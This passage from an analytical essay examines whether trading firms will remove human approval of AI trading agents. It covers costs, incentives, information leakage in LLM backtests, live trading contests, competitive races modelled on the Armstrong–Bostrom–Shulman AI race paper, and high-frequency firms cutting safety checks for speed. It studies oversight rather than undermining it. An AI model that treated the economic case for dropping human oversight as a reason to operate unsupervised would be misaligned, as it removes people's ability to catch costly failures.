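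But even in Rasekhschaffe's American data, most bets seem to have overlapped. One strategy, based on prices and trading volumes, had a skill of 0.0073, barely better than guessing. Forecasts for 2,500 companies on 252 trading days make 630,000 bets a year. If all of them were independent, the formula would give an information ratio of about 5.8. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is a fair substitute here because the strategy bet equally for and against shares, was 1.17 before costs. According to the formula, about 26,000 independent bets would produce that ratio, or 4% of the total. Other causes, such as skill that varies from day to day, may explain some of the gap. Zhang, Wang and Cao (2021), in *Turnover-Adjusted Information Ratio*, extend Grinold's law to include varying skill and trading costs, and find that managers may raise the ratio by trading less.

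### When breadth conflicts with approval

Wider coverage gives a firm a reason to drop human approval only if it also produces more decisions than people can review, which it might not do at Avala. Agents would watch more companies, but Hedgeweek's *AI agent ‘fleets’ could transform hedge fund research, says Avala Global founder* reports that Nettimi still expected the fund to narrow them down to 15 to 20 strong positions a year. The fund would have a better choice of ideas, which would increase its skill per bet. A person can easily approve 20 positions a year, so Avala could keep human approval without losing any of that benefit.

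Ang and his co-authors combine wide analysis with approval in a different way. Their system has 44 agents, which forecast the returns of 18 kinds of asset, build portfolios by 21 methods, and criticise and vote on one another's work. It takes minutes to do work that they say takes a team days or weeks. Ang and his co-authors co-founded Altbridge, a New York company, and may have a commercial interest in the idea. The system produces one recommended portfolio and a memo, so however many agents contribute, an investment committee only has to decide whether to accept or reject one recommendation. In a trial run in March 2026, the portfolio's expected volatility was 7.5%, below the target range of 8% to 12%. Ang and his co-authors treat such a departure as something for the committee to discuss.

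A strategy like Rasekhschaffe's is much harder to supervise trade by trade. Approving 630,000 decisions a year at five minutes each would take 52,500 hours, which is full-time work for about 26 people and would cost $5.3 million at $200,000 per person. The version that combined all the data and traded slowly earned 5.7% a year after trading costs on $100 million, or $5.7 million, so approval would use up nearly all of the profit.

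A firm running such a strategy would approve the model instead, or look over each day's trades as a list. This takes far less time, even when AI generates the signals. Rasekhschaffe's system produced over 500 signals with little correlation to conventional ones, so they probably added independent bets. If a researcher spent a full day reviewing each signal, the work would take two years and cost $400,000, but the firm would pay this only once. Breadth is therefore a strong reason to stop approving individual trades, but a much weaker reason to stop approving models. The case for ending model approval becomes stronger if an agent rewrites its strategy daily, because the firm then has a new model to review every day.

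### Savings on analysts and savings on approvers

Brian Kelly estimates that agents cut his labour costs from about $5 million a year to between $30,000 and $40,000. He told CNBC that the old total included bonuses and office space as well as salaries, while the new one appears to leave out the value of his own time. 华尔街见闻's *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金* notes that Kelly has published no returns, so his firm may have become cheaper to run without becoming more profitable.

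Kelly automated the analysis and some of the checking. One of his agents, Doocy, checks the others' arguments for flaws, though agents built on similar models may miss the same ones. Kelly still makes the final decision, a role he calls "the meat in the chair", according to Exame's *Como um gestor cortou custos em 99% trocando equipe por inteligência artificial*.

Suppose a fund spends $5 million a year on analysis and $200,000 on a human approver. If agents do the analysis for $40,000, the fund saves $4.96 million and keeps human approval. Dismissing the approver would save only another $200,000. But once analysis is cheaper, her share of these costs rises from 4% to 83%, so she is the obvious target when the fund next looks for savings.

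Approval may also become more expensive. If the agents produce ten times as many proposals as the analysts did, the fund needs ten approvers to read them with the same care, at a cost of $2 million a year. In a market that never closes, keeping one approver on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least four full-time employees, and more with holidays. Kelly used to have staff in New York, Hong Kong and California and now values not having to wake anyone at 3 a.m. to check prices. His agents can find a trade at that hour, but it has to wait until he is up, and a signal with a 10-minute half-life will be worthless by then. For a small firm in such a market, dropping approval could save more than the analysts' salaries suggest.

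Job cuts at larger companies provide little evidence about the people who approve trades. Yoni Assia, chief executive of the broker eToro, announced a staff cut of about 7% and mentioned automation and AI. The company behind the brokers FXCM and Tradu planned to cut more than 100 jobs and named "agentic AI" as one factor. Finance Magnates' *AI Is Slowing Hiring at Prop Firms, Not Replacing Traders* asks whether AI is causing such cuts or is just a convenient label for them. Total job numbers also do not separate people who approve trades from programmers and customer-service staff.

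Poesis hopes to get most of the labour savings while keeping human approval. People familiar with its plans said it could manage billions of dollars with fewer than 100 employees, according to *Goldman Sachs and Capital Group Veterans Will Open Poesis’s AI-Run Equity Strategy*.

### How pay passes the gain to decision-makers

The people who decide how closely a fund supervises its trading systems usually work for, or own, its management company, which is a separate business from the fund. The company's share of any gain from removing approval depends on the gain's source. Poesis will charge outside investors 1% of their assets a year and 20% of profits. If a $500 million fund charged the same fees and removing approval raised its trading profit by $3 million, the management company would receive $600,000 and the clients would keep $2.4 million.

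If the company also dismisses a $200,000 approver, it keeps the whole $200,000, because the 1% fee brings in $5 million however little the company spends on staff. A dollar saved on salaries is therefore worth as much to the company as five dollars of extra trading profit. (Some funds bill staff costs directly to their clients, who then get the saving.)

Bonuses pass part of the gain to individuals. A bank trader whose bonus is 5% of her desk's profit would receive $150,000 of the same $3 million. A risk officer on a fixed salary would receive nothing, and might lose his job if an unsupervised system failed. This could be another reason for the caution that participants at the Bank of England's roundtables saw in risk functions. A bank is therefore likely to supervise its systems less if it lets the trading desk decide how much supervision they need.

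Performance fees reward profits more than they punish losses. A management company that takes 20% of a $50 million gain does not refund 20% of a $50 million loss. Many funds soften this by charging no further performance fee until clients have recovered their losses, and clients can also leave. A manager who hopes to collect fees for another twenty years therefore has a good reason to pay for supervision, while a trader who expects to change jobs after the next bonus has less reason to. Kelly trades only his own money, so he keeps all the profit and bears all the loss. The founders of Poesis will soon earn performance fees on other people's money and still plan to approve each trade, but with a three-year holding period they would gain very little by stopping.

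## Whether autonomous AI traders earn more

Skipping a five-minute approval or having an agent cover 200 companies earns a firm more only if the agent's predictions are better than guesses. Developers of trading agents have reported double-digit and even triple-digit yearly returns, but these come from tests on past prices, which a language model may have read about during its training.

### When the model has read the answers

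To backtest a trading system, a researcher feeds it old prices and news day by day and adds up what its trades would have earned. The test is fair only if the system has no information about what happened next. A language model is trained on text published up to a cutoff date, and some of that text describes how markets moved. If the training text includes reports that Nvidia's shares rose sharply in 2023, the model can "predict" the rise when a researcher tests whether it would buy Nvidia in January 2023. Researchers call this problem information leakage.

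In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how much agents' returns fall once leakage is impossible. They ran five published agent systems (FinMem, FinAgent, QuantAgent, FinCON and TradingAgents) on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. The systems traded Nasdaq-100 shares in two six-month periods. The training data could include information about the first, April to September 2021, but not about the second, July to December 2024. The market rose by about 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second, so a weaker market does not explain lower returns in the second.

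After the cutoff, returns fell by 50% for TradingAgents, the smallest drop of any system, and by 72% for FinMem. At those rates, a 40% return before the cutoff would shrink to between 11% and 20%. Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62%. Another experiment altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing real prices with random ones. Depending on the system, 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same, which suggests that the agents were relying on something other than their inputs.

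Li and colleagues conclude that the profits fall to "a statistical zero", but their own results don't support this, since a return that falls by half is still positive. They also tested agents from July 2024 to June 2025, after GPT-4o's release, and three of them (TradingAgents, HedgeAgents and FinRobot) beat buying and holding on all six assets, which included Apple, Tesla and Bitcoin. Results from one year and six assets are only weak evidence of skill, but they don't support the claim that profits were zero. The 2021 and 2024 windows may also have differed in ways unrelated to what GPT-4o had memorised, such as which shares led the market.

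A model can also recall past price moves without this improving its forecasts. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses correlated at 0.69 with the actual moves, against 0.25 for periods after its training cutoff. But when Wang gave it market data and asked for forecasts, its forecasts were no better with the companies' names than without them.

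Backtests can also leak future information through their timestamps. Many match news to prices by calendar date, so a headline from 16:05 appears next to a closing price set at 16:00. Wang used 2026 data to test a simple rule of buying a share after good earnings news and betting against it after bad news. The rule earned 32 basis points a trade when news was matched by date, but lost 6.7 basis points when it could use each headline only after publication. Xia and colleagues found that proper time ordering of training and test data was reported for only 50 of the 80 trading systems in their core sample.

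### Contests on live markets

A live contest rules out this kind of leakage because future prices have not been recorded anywhere. The start-up Nof1 ran the first season of its Alpha Arena from 18 October to 3 November 2025. It gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency perpetuals without human intervention. These contracts track a coin's price, never expire and allow bets with borrowed money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances ranging from $12,231 for Qwen3 Max to $4,126 for GPT-5. DeepSeek also made a little money, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok lost 42% to 58%. Together, the six lost 29.5% of their $60,000. The models received only numerical data, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, so the contest did not test whether they could profit from reading news.

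Nof1 held another round in late November, with eight models trading American shares. By 8 December only Grok 4.20 was in profit, ForkLog reports. A different version of Grok had come fifth of six in the cryptocurrency round.

In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) ran a larger trial with simulated portfolios. From 18 August to 24 October 2025, 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4, divided their money each day among 15 American shares and funds, or among bets on the prediction market Polymarket. All 21 made money on shares, but only four did on Polymarket. Models that did well in one market did not tend to do well in the other.

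A third contest, Agent Market Arena, produced one of the best results for agents. *Fin-Analyst*, a system that combines language models with fixed signals, gained 13.5% trading Tesla between 11 May and 26 June 2026, while Tesla's shares fell by 14.7%, according to *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026). It came first among the agents entered, but the best of many entries over seven weeks will usually look good even if none has any skill. *When Agents Trade* (2025), which introduced the arena, found that an agent's design affected results more than its underlying model.

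The largest record comes from DX Research Group, which built two trading platforms for customers' agents. On the first, DX Terminal Pro, customers funded 3,505 accounts with real money, and agents running on a Qwen3 model traded joke cryptocurrencies for 21 days in February and March 2026. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) reports that the median account lost about half its money and that 16.2% made a profit. The platform charged 2.3% on every trade and regularly eliminated the weakest coin, so the agents faced unusually bad odds.

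The second platform charged far lower fees, but its agents still lost money between June and August 2026, and would have lost $148,000 even without fees. Over four days in August, 41% of their completed trades were profitable, compared with 50% for a sample of retail traders on the same exchange. The sample came from a leaderboard, which may favour good traders. But most of the agents' trades were simulated with no allowance for price impact, which made their results look better than they would have been in real trading. Barton and his colleagues work for the company that built the platforms, so they had little reason to exaggerate the losses.

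### A longer test against an index

Almost any portfolio of shares looks good in a rising market, so an agent's return should be compared with the return from simply buying the index, as Wang's benchmark does. Six models from four companies traded 56 large American shares with a simulated $100,000, making decisions once every five trading days. They saw only headlines published before each decision and paid realistic trading costs. The 91 runs replayed most of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020.

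| Trial | Length | Worst to best return | Buying and holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrencies | 16 days | −59% to +22% | – |
| LiveTradeBench, shares | 50 trading days | +1.8% to +6.3% | – |
| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | 50 trading days | −58% to +21% | – |
| Fin-Analyst, Tesla | 7 weeks | +13.5% (one agent) | −14.7% |
| Wang, shares in 2026 | 217 trading days | −0.6% to +8.1% (model averages) | +12.1% |

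In 2026, every model earned less on average than an S&P 500 index fund. In 2022, every model lost less than the index, mostly because the agents kept over half their money in cash. To separate skill from such effects, Wang estimated each run's alpha, the return not explained by its exposure to the market and to styles such as growth shares. None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant, and the average was −2.3% a year. The agents' trades did about as well as trades in random shares from the same industry on the same day. A simple trend-following rule beat every model's average in 2026 and 2020, but not in 2022.

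These results are stronger evidence than the short contests that agents lack skill at picking shares, but they don't cover every way an agent might make money. An agent that looks for bargains among obscure companies, where few analysts compete with it, might do better than one choosing among 56 of the most closely watched shares in the world. Wang also gave the agents a general-purpose prompt, whereas a trading firm would supply its own data and signals.

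Differences between models were hard to distinguish from luck. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

Most of the models in the 2025 contests now have successors, but the few tests of newer models have found no clear improvement. Wang's six models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, whose training data run into 2026. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 real trading situations with three recent models, including Claude Fable 5, and could not tell which made better decisions. Running Claude Fable 5 through the set cost $204, compared with $8 for Qwen3.7-plus. In LiveTradeBench, models' scores on a popular ranking of general ability barely correlated with their returns on shares. None of these trials included the most capable models released in September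 2026, which may trade better.

### How many years a record needs

Suppose a fund earns 5% a year more than cash on average, with a volatility of 10%. Its Sharpe ratio is 0.5. After T years, its average yearly return will typically differ from 5% by about 10%/√T because of luck. Dividing the 5% by this error gives

t = 0.5 × √T

Statisticians usually want t to reach 1.96, since a fund with no skill would land further than that from zero, in either direction, only 5% of the time. Setting t to 1.96 gives

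T = (1.96 / 0.5)² ≈ 15.4 years

Even this is optimistic, because luck is as likely to lower the fund's measured ratio as to raise it. A fund with a true ratio of 0.5 has only a 50% chance of passing the test after 15.4 years. For an 80% chance, 1.96 becomes 2.8 and the fund needs about 31 years. Higher ratios need far less time:

| True Sharpe ratio | Time for a 50% chance of passing | Time for an 80% chance |
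|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.4 years | 31 years |
| 1 | 3.8 years | 7.8 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 10 | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

Under the formula, a Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a margin of error of 1.96 in either direction, for a total width of about 3.9. Wang got the same width from agents' actual returns. A measured ratio of 1.5 after a year is therefore consistent with a true ratio below zero.

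The calculation also assumes that the strategy stays the same. A fund that replaces its language model every year will never have a 15-year record for any one model. A track record can also miss rare disasters. A strategy that earns a steady 8% a year but loses everything once in 20 years will probably have an excellent record after ten years.

Established automated market makers earn a small margin on each of a huge number of trades, so good and bad luck average out quickly. A firm with a Sharpe ratio of 10 could confirm its profits within weeks. These firms' profits are well documented, and they earn them without a person approving each quote. But they rely mainly on fixed rules and statistical models that people have tested beforehand. Their success shows that removing human approval can be profitable in market making, but it isn't evidence that a language model can pick shares. Optiver's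 *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* describes one market maker giving language models the exam it sets its interns, which is a smaller step than letting them trade.

The same caution applies to headlines about computer-driven funds, because the category includes strategies that firms have used since long before language models existed. Computer-driven funds that bet on and against shares gained 3.46% in September 2026, while similar funds run on fundamental research lost 0.55%, according to Goldman Sachs figures in Reuters' *Hedge funds struggle for September gains as rate, AI swings bite*.

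### The records of AI-run funds

Bridgewater's AIA Macro fund has the most substantial record of any fund whose managers say it relies on AI. The fund, which uses machine learning and manages over $4.5 billion, gained 16.4% in 2026 up to 29 September, according to an unnamed source in Reuters' *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say*. The S&P 500 rose 11.5% in the first nine months of the year, and the average hedge fund rose about 7%. But a client would have earned slightly more in Bridgewater's main fund, Pure Alpha, which gained 18.4%.

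AIA Macro has returned 13.2% a year since its launch in late 2023. With a record of about 2.75 years, it needs a Sharpe ratio of almost 1.2 to pass the test above. If cash paid 4% a year, the fund beat cash by about 9 percentage points a year and would pass only if its volatility was below about 8%, but Reuters does not report the fund's volatility. It is also unclear how much can be learned from the fund about removing human approval, because Bridgewater has 80 people working on its AI investor and reportedly does not let AI decide trades on its own.

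Poesis has a much shorter record. Its AI Clarity portfolio lost 0.3% in October 2026, while the S&P 500 lost almost 1%, according to The Insider's *Бывшие управляющие Capital Group и Goldman Sachs запускают хедж-фонд*. A Bloomberg index of hedge fund returns fell by 1.7% that month, Hindustan Times' *Lessons from a miserable month for hedge funds* reports. But a portfolio chosen without skill would beat the S&P 500 by 0.7 points or more in roughly three months out of ten, assuming the gap between their returns has a volatility of 5% a year, or about 1.4% a month. The founders have had money in the strategy since August, but The Insider gives no return for August or September.

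Firms can choose which results to publish and when, so even a good record may be misleading. For example, a fund that trails the index can wait for a better month before mentioning its returns to a journalist. People approve Poesis's trades, so even a long record from Poesis could not show what a firm gains by removing human approval.

### Nobody has tested approval itself

None of these trials and records compares the same system with and without human approval. A contest in which every agent trades without approval can show that agents lose money, but not whether a person would have prevented the losses or added to them.

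Yu and colleagues measured what happened when agents' decisions took effect several days late. A two-day delay made almost no difference on shares, so a five-minute wait for human approval would have cost nothing measurable there. Delays on Polymarket cost about 2%.

Barton and colleagues reconstructed 6,400 past positions, replacing the agents' decisions about when to sell with a fixed rule that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. This improved the result by 39 basis points per position, mostly by preventing very large losses, though the agents would still have lost money overall. Less autonomy was better in this case, but the improvement came from a mechanical rule, which needs no one's approval and causes no delay. Wang similarly found that agents reliably followed a simple rule about holding cash.

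A firm could test how human approval affects returns by giving the same agent two accounts and having a person approve the trades in only one. The accounts would hold similar portfolios, so most market swings would cancel out. If approval cost 1% a year and the gap between the accounts had a volatility of 1%, the difference would show in about four years instead of 15. The firm could also record every trade the approver rejects and later work out what it would have earned. Neither method would reveal much about rare failures, because four years of data would probably not show a rise in the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 2%.

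### Why firms may drop approval without proof

A firm acts on the gains it expects, and it can be wrong about them for a long time before the error is clear from its results. If a manager believes an unsupervised agent will give her fund a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 when the true figure is zero, she may need more than a decade of returns to find out.

Lucky results also encourage people to use AI traders, especially when a firm has tested many strategies and kept the best. On DX Terminal Pro, 16.2% of customers, or about 570 people, made a profit. Each of them could reasonably suspect that their agent was good at trading, although the median account lost half its money. Companies that promote agents can gain from this impression. Nof1's main business is a system that helps retail traders build their own agents, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026), although its founder also said that giving a language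 model money and leaving it to trade is "not a thing yet".

A fund manager can profit from clients' belief in AI even if she doesn't share it. If describing a fund as AI-run attracts $100 million, a 1% management fee brings in $1 million a year, starting long before anyone can tell whether the AI has any skill. This gives her a reason to adopt AI agents, but not necessarily to stop approving their trades, since some clients may prefer that a person approve them.

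The savings from removing approval, by contrast, are certain and appear in the first year's accounts. A $500 million fund that dismisses a $200,000-a-year approver saves 0.04% of its assets annually. It comes out ahead as long as its returns fall by less than that, so the agent does not have to beat the market, or even improve. But if the difference between its returns with and without approval has a volatility of 1% a year, the fund would need about 2,400 years of data to detect a fall of 0.04%, so it could not realistically use its returns to show that the approver was worth her salary.

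## How competition presses firms to supervise less

A firm with no rivals could keep a $200,000 approver for years and hardly notice the cost. Competition makes this harder, because clients and trades can move to a firm that is cheaper or faster. Two competing firms may then both stop supervising, even though each would earn more if both kept supervising.

### Two firms and one choice

Suppose two similar trading firms each decide whether to keep requiring human approval for trades. If both keep it, each earns $10 million a year. If only one drops it, that firm acts on signals first and undercuts its rival's fees, so it earns $13 million and the rival earns $5 million. If both drop it, neither gets ahead, but both have cut their fees and paid for faster systems, so each earns $7 million.

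| | B supervises | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A supervises | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 13 |
| A stops | A 13, B 5 | A 7, B 7 |

If B supervises, A earns 13 by stopping and 10 by supervising. If B stops, A earns 7 by stopping and 5 by supervising. Stopping is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both stop, and each earns 7 instead of the 10 it would have earned if both had supervised. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

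These payoffs leave out failures. Suppose that failures cost an unsupervised firm 4 a year on average:

| | B supervises | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A supervises | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 9 |
| A stops | A 9, B 5 | A 3, B 3 |

A now earns more by supervising than by stopping, whether B supervises (10 rather than 9) or stops (5 rather than 3). Both firms keep approval without any rule or agreement, although competition is as fierce as before.

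The outcome depends on the expected cost of failure. Above 3, supervising is the best choice whatever the rival does, and below 2, stopping supervision is. In between, each firm does best by doing the opposite of its rival. At a cost of 2.5, for example, a firm whose rival supervises earns 10.5 by stopping, while a firm whose rival has stopped earns 5 by supervising and only 4.5 by stopping. One firm can therefore supervise while the other does not, with each making its most profitable choice.

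The firm counts only its own share of the cost. If the cost is 4 and others bear three quarters of it, the firm subtracts 1 and stops supervising.

Firms that compete year after year have another reason to keep supervising. A firm that stops earns 13 instead of 10 in the first year, but if its rival then stops too, it earns 7 instead of 10 in every later year. Even if failures cost nothing, it can be in both firms' interest to keep supervising if a dollar of next year's profit is worth at least 50 cents to them today. But this works only if each firm notices when the other stops, and it is harder with twenty rivals than with one.

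### How the number of rivals changes the risk

Most firms can cut supervision gradually instead of dropping it altogether. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models gradual cuts of this kind by teams racing to build the first powerful AI. It also applies the model to other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team in the model has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad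 as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But if the team would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n on average. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

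se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

(or s = 1, if the formula gives more than 1). Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the size of the leader's lead limits how safe it can be. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3 over the runner-up, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up would benefit from cutting its own precautions to overtake it. If teams know only their own capability, the weakest take the most risk.

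Setting μ = 2 and e = 1 in the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity helps. With five teams that know nothing, halving e reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

Extra teams can make the race safer when capability matters much more than haste and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win. With μ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%. If μ and e are both low, the race can also be safer when teams know everyone's capability rather than only their own. With two teams and both values at 0.5, this knowledge lowers the risk from 78% to 67%.

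These percentages are a poor guide to finance because, in the model, one team takes the whole prize and a disaster costs every team everything, whereas trading firms compete for thousands of small prizes a day and usually survive a rival's failure. But μ has a useful counterpart in trading, which is how much skill matters compared with haste. Haste matters little to a fund that holds shares for three years and much more to firms that react to the same public price change. The result about knowledge also doesn't justify letting firms hide how they supervise, because the teams in the model learn about one another's capability, not one another's safety.

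### The race to trade first

The best-documented race in finance is over stale quotes. Suppose a market maker offers to sell shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index at $100.02. The price of S&P 500 futures (contracts to buy or sell the index at a later date) jumps in Chicago, and the fund's shares are now worth $100.05. Until the market maker cancels its offer, anyone who accepts it makes 3 cents a share.

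If five equally fast firms, including the market maker, see the jump at the same instant, the market maker sends a message to cancel its quote and the other four send orders to buy. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the market maker gets there first only one time in five and loses money the rest of the time. To cover these losses, it quotes worse prices to everybody. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of exchanges, which trade continuously and handle orders one by one. This design lets somebody profit even from news that everyone sees simultaneously.

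Firms responded by becoming faster. The median duration of these arbitrage opportunities between S&P 500 futures and the matching fund fell from 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but their profitability stayed constant, according to Romero's summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (2015). A firm that needed 50 milliseconds to react could have caught more than half of the opportunities in 2005 but fewer than half in 2011.

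The total profit did not shrink as firms got faster, because speed affects only who wins it. The profit from each opportunity depends on how far the price has jumped past the stale quote, and the number of opportunities depends on how often prices jump. Faster computers don't change either of these. In most businesses, new competitors reduce profits by charging less, but here they spend on microwave links and specialised hardware instead, and every firm has to keep spending to hold its place. Budish and his co-authors estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

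### Counting the races in London

Ordinary market data record successful trades but not failed attempts, so researchers could not use them to identify who lost a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used records of every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the exchange's replies to traders who were too late. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages and cover the shares of 350 large British companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. The study counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

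Shares in the FTSE 100 index of the largest companies averaged 537 races each per day, or about one a minute. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The margins were so small that in about 4% of races the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's and won only because of random delays in the exchange's computers. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses.

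The average race was worth only about £2, but together races are worth about £60 million a year in the UK and $5 billion in stock markets worldwide. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost investors 0.53 basis points on trades outside them, or about $210 on a $4 million purchase. Market makers build this cost into the gap between their buying and selling prices, and eliminating the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%.

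The global figure is much less certain than the London counts. It is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading on one exchange in 2015, and ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. It also leaves out futures, currencies and government bonds, where similar races occur.

Bartlett and McCrary (2016), in *How Rigged Are Stock Markets*, studied trades priced from the public feed that combines quotes from all US exchanges, which lags behind the exchanges' own feeds. They found little sign that fast traders used the lag to trade against stale quotes. This seems to conflict with the London data, but both findings can be right, because the US study covers only one way to exploit a stale price and the London data cover races on the exchange itself.

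### Whether the race weakened supervision

Competition for speed can give firms a reason to skip safety checks, because checks take time. If a check on order size took 10 microseconds, a firm that ran it would lose a typical London race to an otherwise equal rival that skipped it. A firm can also win more races without weakening its checks, for example by renting a microwave link.

For *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed more than 30 technology vendors, brokers, trading firms, exchanges and clearinghouses. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies than to others, and said they did so to reduce delays. A few deployed new strategies within minutes by altering old code. One firm added checks after an algorithm ran out of control, but a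 bug in the fix caused a second one to do the same. Two thirds of the proprietary trading firms had had at least one such incident.

Brokers faced the same pressure. Some advertised how quickly they could check a customer's orders, and others left checking to the exchanges, whose controls did not catch every error. An earlier Chicago Fed letter describes how trading firms also gained speed through "unfiltered sponsored access", sending orders to an exchange under a broker's name without going through the broker's checks. From July 2011, US regulators required brokers to control the risks of customers with direct access.

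This is good evidence that competition can weaken supervision, since the firms themselves gave speed as their reason. But it is old, and the letter does not give the number of trading firms behind "most". Software had already replaced people in supervising these orders, because nobody can approve an order in 10 microseconds, and the firms then cut some of those automated checks to compete.

Skipping a check can make financial sense even when failures are very expensive. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the market maker Knight Capital flooded the New York Stock Exchange with orders, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Suppose skipping checks won a firm an extra 1% of the $5 billion global prize, or $50 million a year. The firm would gain money on average unless skipping them raised its yearly chance of a loss like Knight's by more than 11 percentage points. Its owners might still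 refuse, since such a loss could bankrupt them.

An exchange can remove the advantage by running the checks itself, because the delay is then the same for everyone who trades there. But exchanges differ in how many checks they run and how long the checks take, so an exchange with thorough checks may lose orders to a quicker one.

### Auctions that take away the advantage of speed

Budish and colleagues propose a more thorough remedy, the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, treats them as if they had arrived at the same time, and matches them all at a single price.

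In the earlier example, the market maker would have until the end of the interval to cancel its $100.02 offer. If it failed to, the four buyers would have to outbid one another, pushing the price towards $100.05 and leaving them almost no profit. A firm that is 100 microseconds faster than its rivals benefits only when prices jump in the last 100 microseconds, or 0.1%, of the interval.

Batching would also let firms run safety checks with almost no competitive disadvantage. A 10-microsecond check that loses a race in a continuous market would hardly ever matter if auctions were 100,000 microseconds apart. In a letter to the US futures regulator that accompanied the 2013 version of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish and his co-authors argued that batching removes the incentive to sacrifice the robustness of code for speed. Batching would not make it practical for humans to approve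 individual orders, because an approver who takes five minutes would miss 3,000 auctions.

Batch auctions have little track record. The Chicago Stock Exchange applied to US regulators in 2015 to run one, called SNAP, according to the Chicago Fed's *A New Approach to Stock Market Execution* (2015). It was meant for institutions with large orders and would run only on demand, so the continuous market and its races would continue the rest of the time. Several exchanges have proposed "speed bumps" to deal with stale quotes, but by 2021 regulators had not broadly agreed on what to do, Aquilina and colleagues report. They add that the firms that profit from the race have a strong incentive to preserve the current design. Their estimate that trading costs would fall by 17% is calculated from races in a continuous market, so a real batch market could save investors more or less.

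### Where the pressure is weak

Most investment strategies don't depend on microseconds. If a signal loses half its value every 30 days, a five-minute approval costs about 0.008% of that value, or about 0.02% of the profit if trading costs take half of the value. In the two-firm game, dropping approval would then raise a firm's payoff from 10 to about 10.002 instead of 13, and even a tiny expected cost of failure would make approval worth keeping.

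Funds that trade slowly compete on fees, but paying someone to approve trades adds little to those fees. If a $500 million fund dismissed its $200,000-a-year approver and passed on the whole saving, it could lower a 1% fee to 0.96%, and few clients would switch funds for that. The pressure to supervise less is stronger on firms that make too many trades to approve one by one, though they can approve the model instead.

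Clients may also pay for control, as Poesis hopes they will. At a 1% fee, a fund needs $20 million of extra investment to cover an approver who costs $200,000 a year. If approval also makes the fund miss trades, bringing the total cost to $3 million a year, the fund needs $300 million of extra investment. Clients' preference for control can therefore easily support an approver at a slow fund, but it would have to be very strong to support one at a fast fund.

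The Chicago Fed reports that Knight's clients TD Ameritrade, Scottrade and E*Trade, all brokers, stopped sending it orders for a time, but only after its loss. The risk of losing clients this way raises a firm's expected cost of failure and so gives it more reason to supervise, provided that it takes the risk seriously before anything goes wrong.

Finally, careful firms may outlast reckless ones. Knight came close to bankruptcy, and if enough reckless firms fail, the market will consist mostly of careful ones. This process protects well against frequent failures but very little against rare ones. If reckless firms had a 20% chance of a fatal failure each year, half would be gone in about three years. If their chance were 2% a year, and that of careful firms 1%, about 82% of the reckless firms and 90% of the careful ones would survive ten years. A careful firm that loses clients every year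 could close long before its reckless rivals fail.

### Banks and brokers in 2025 and 2026

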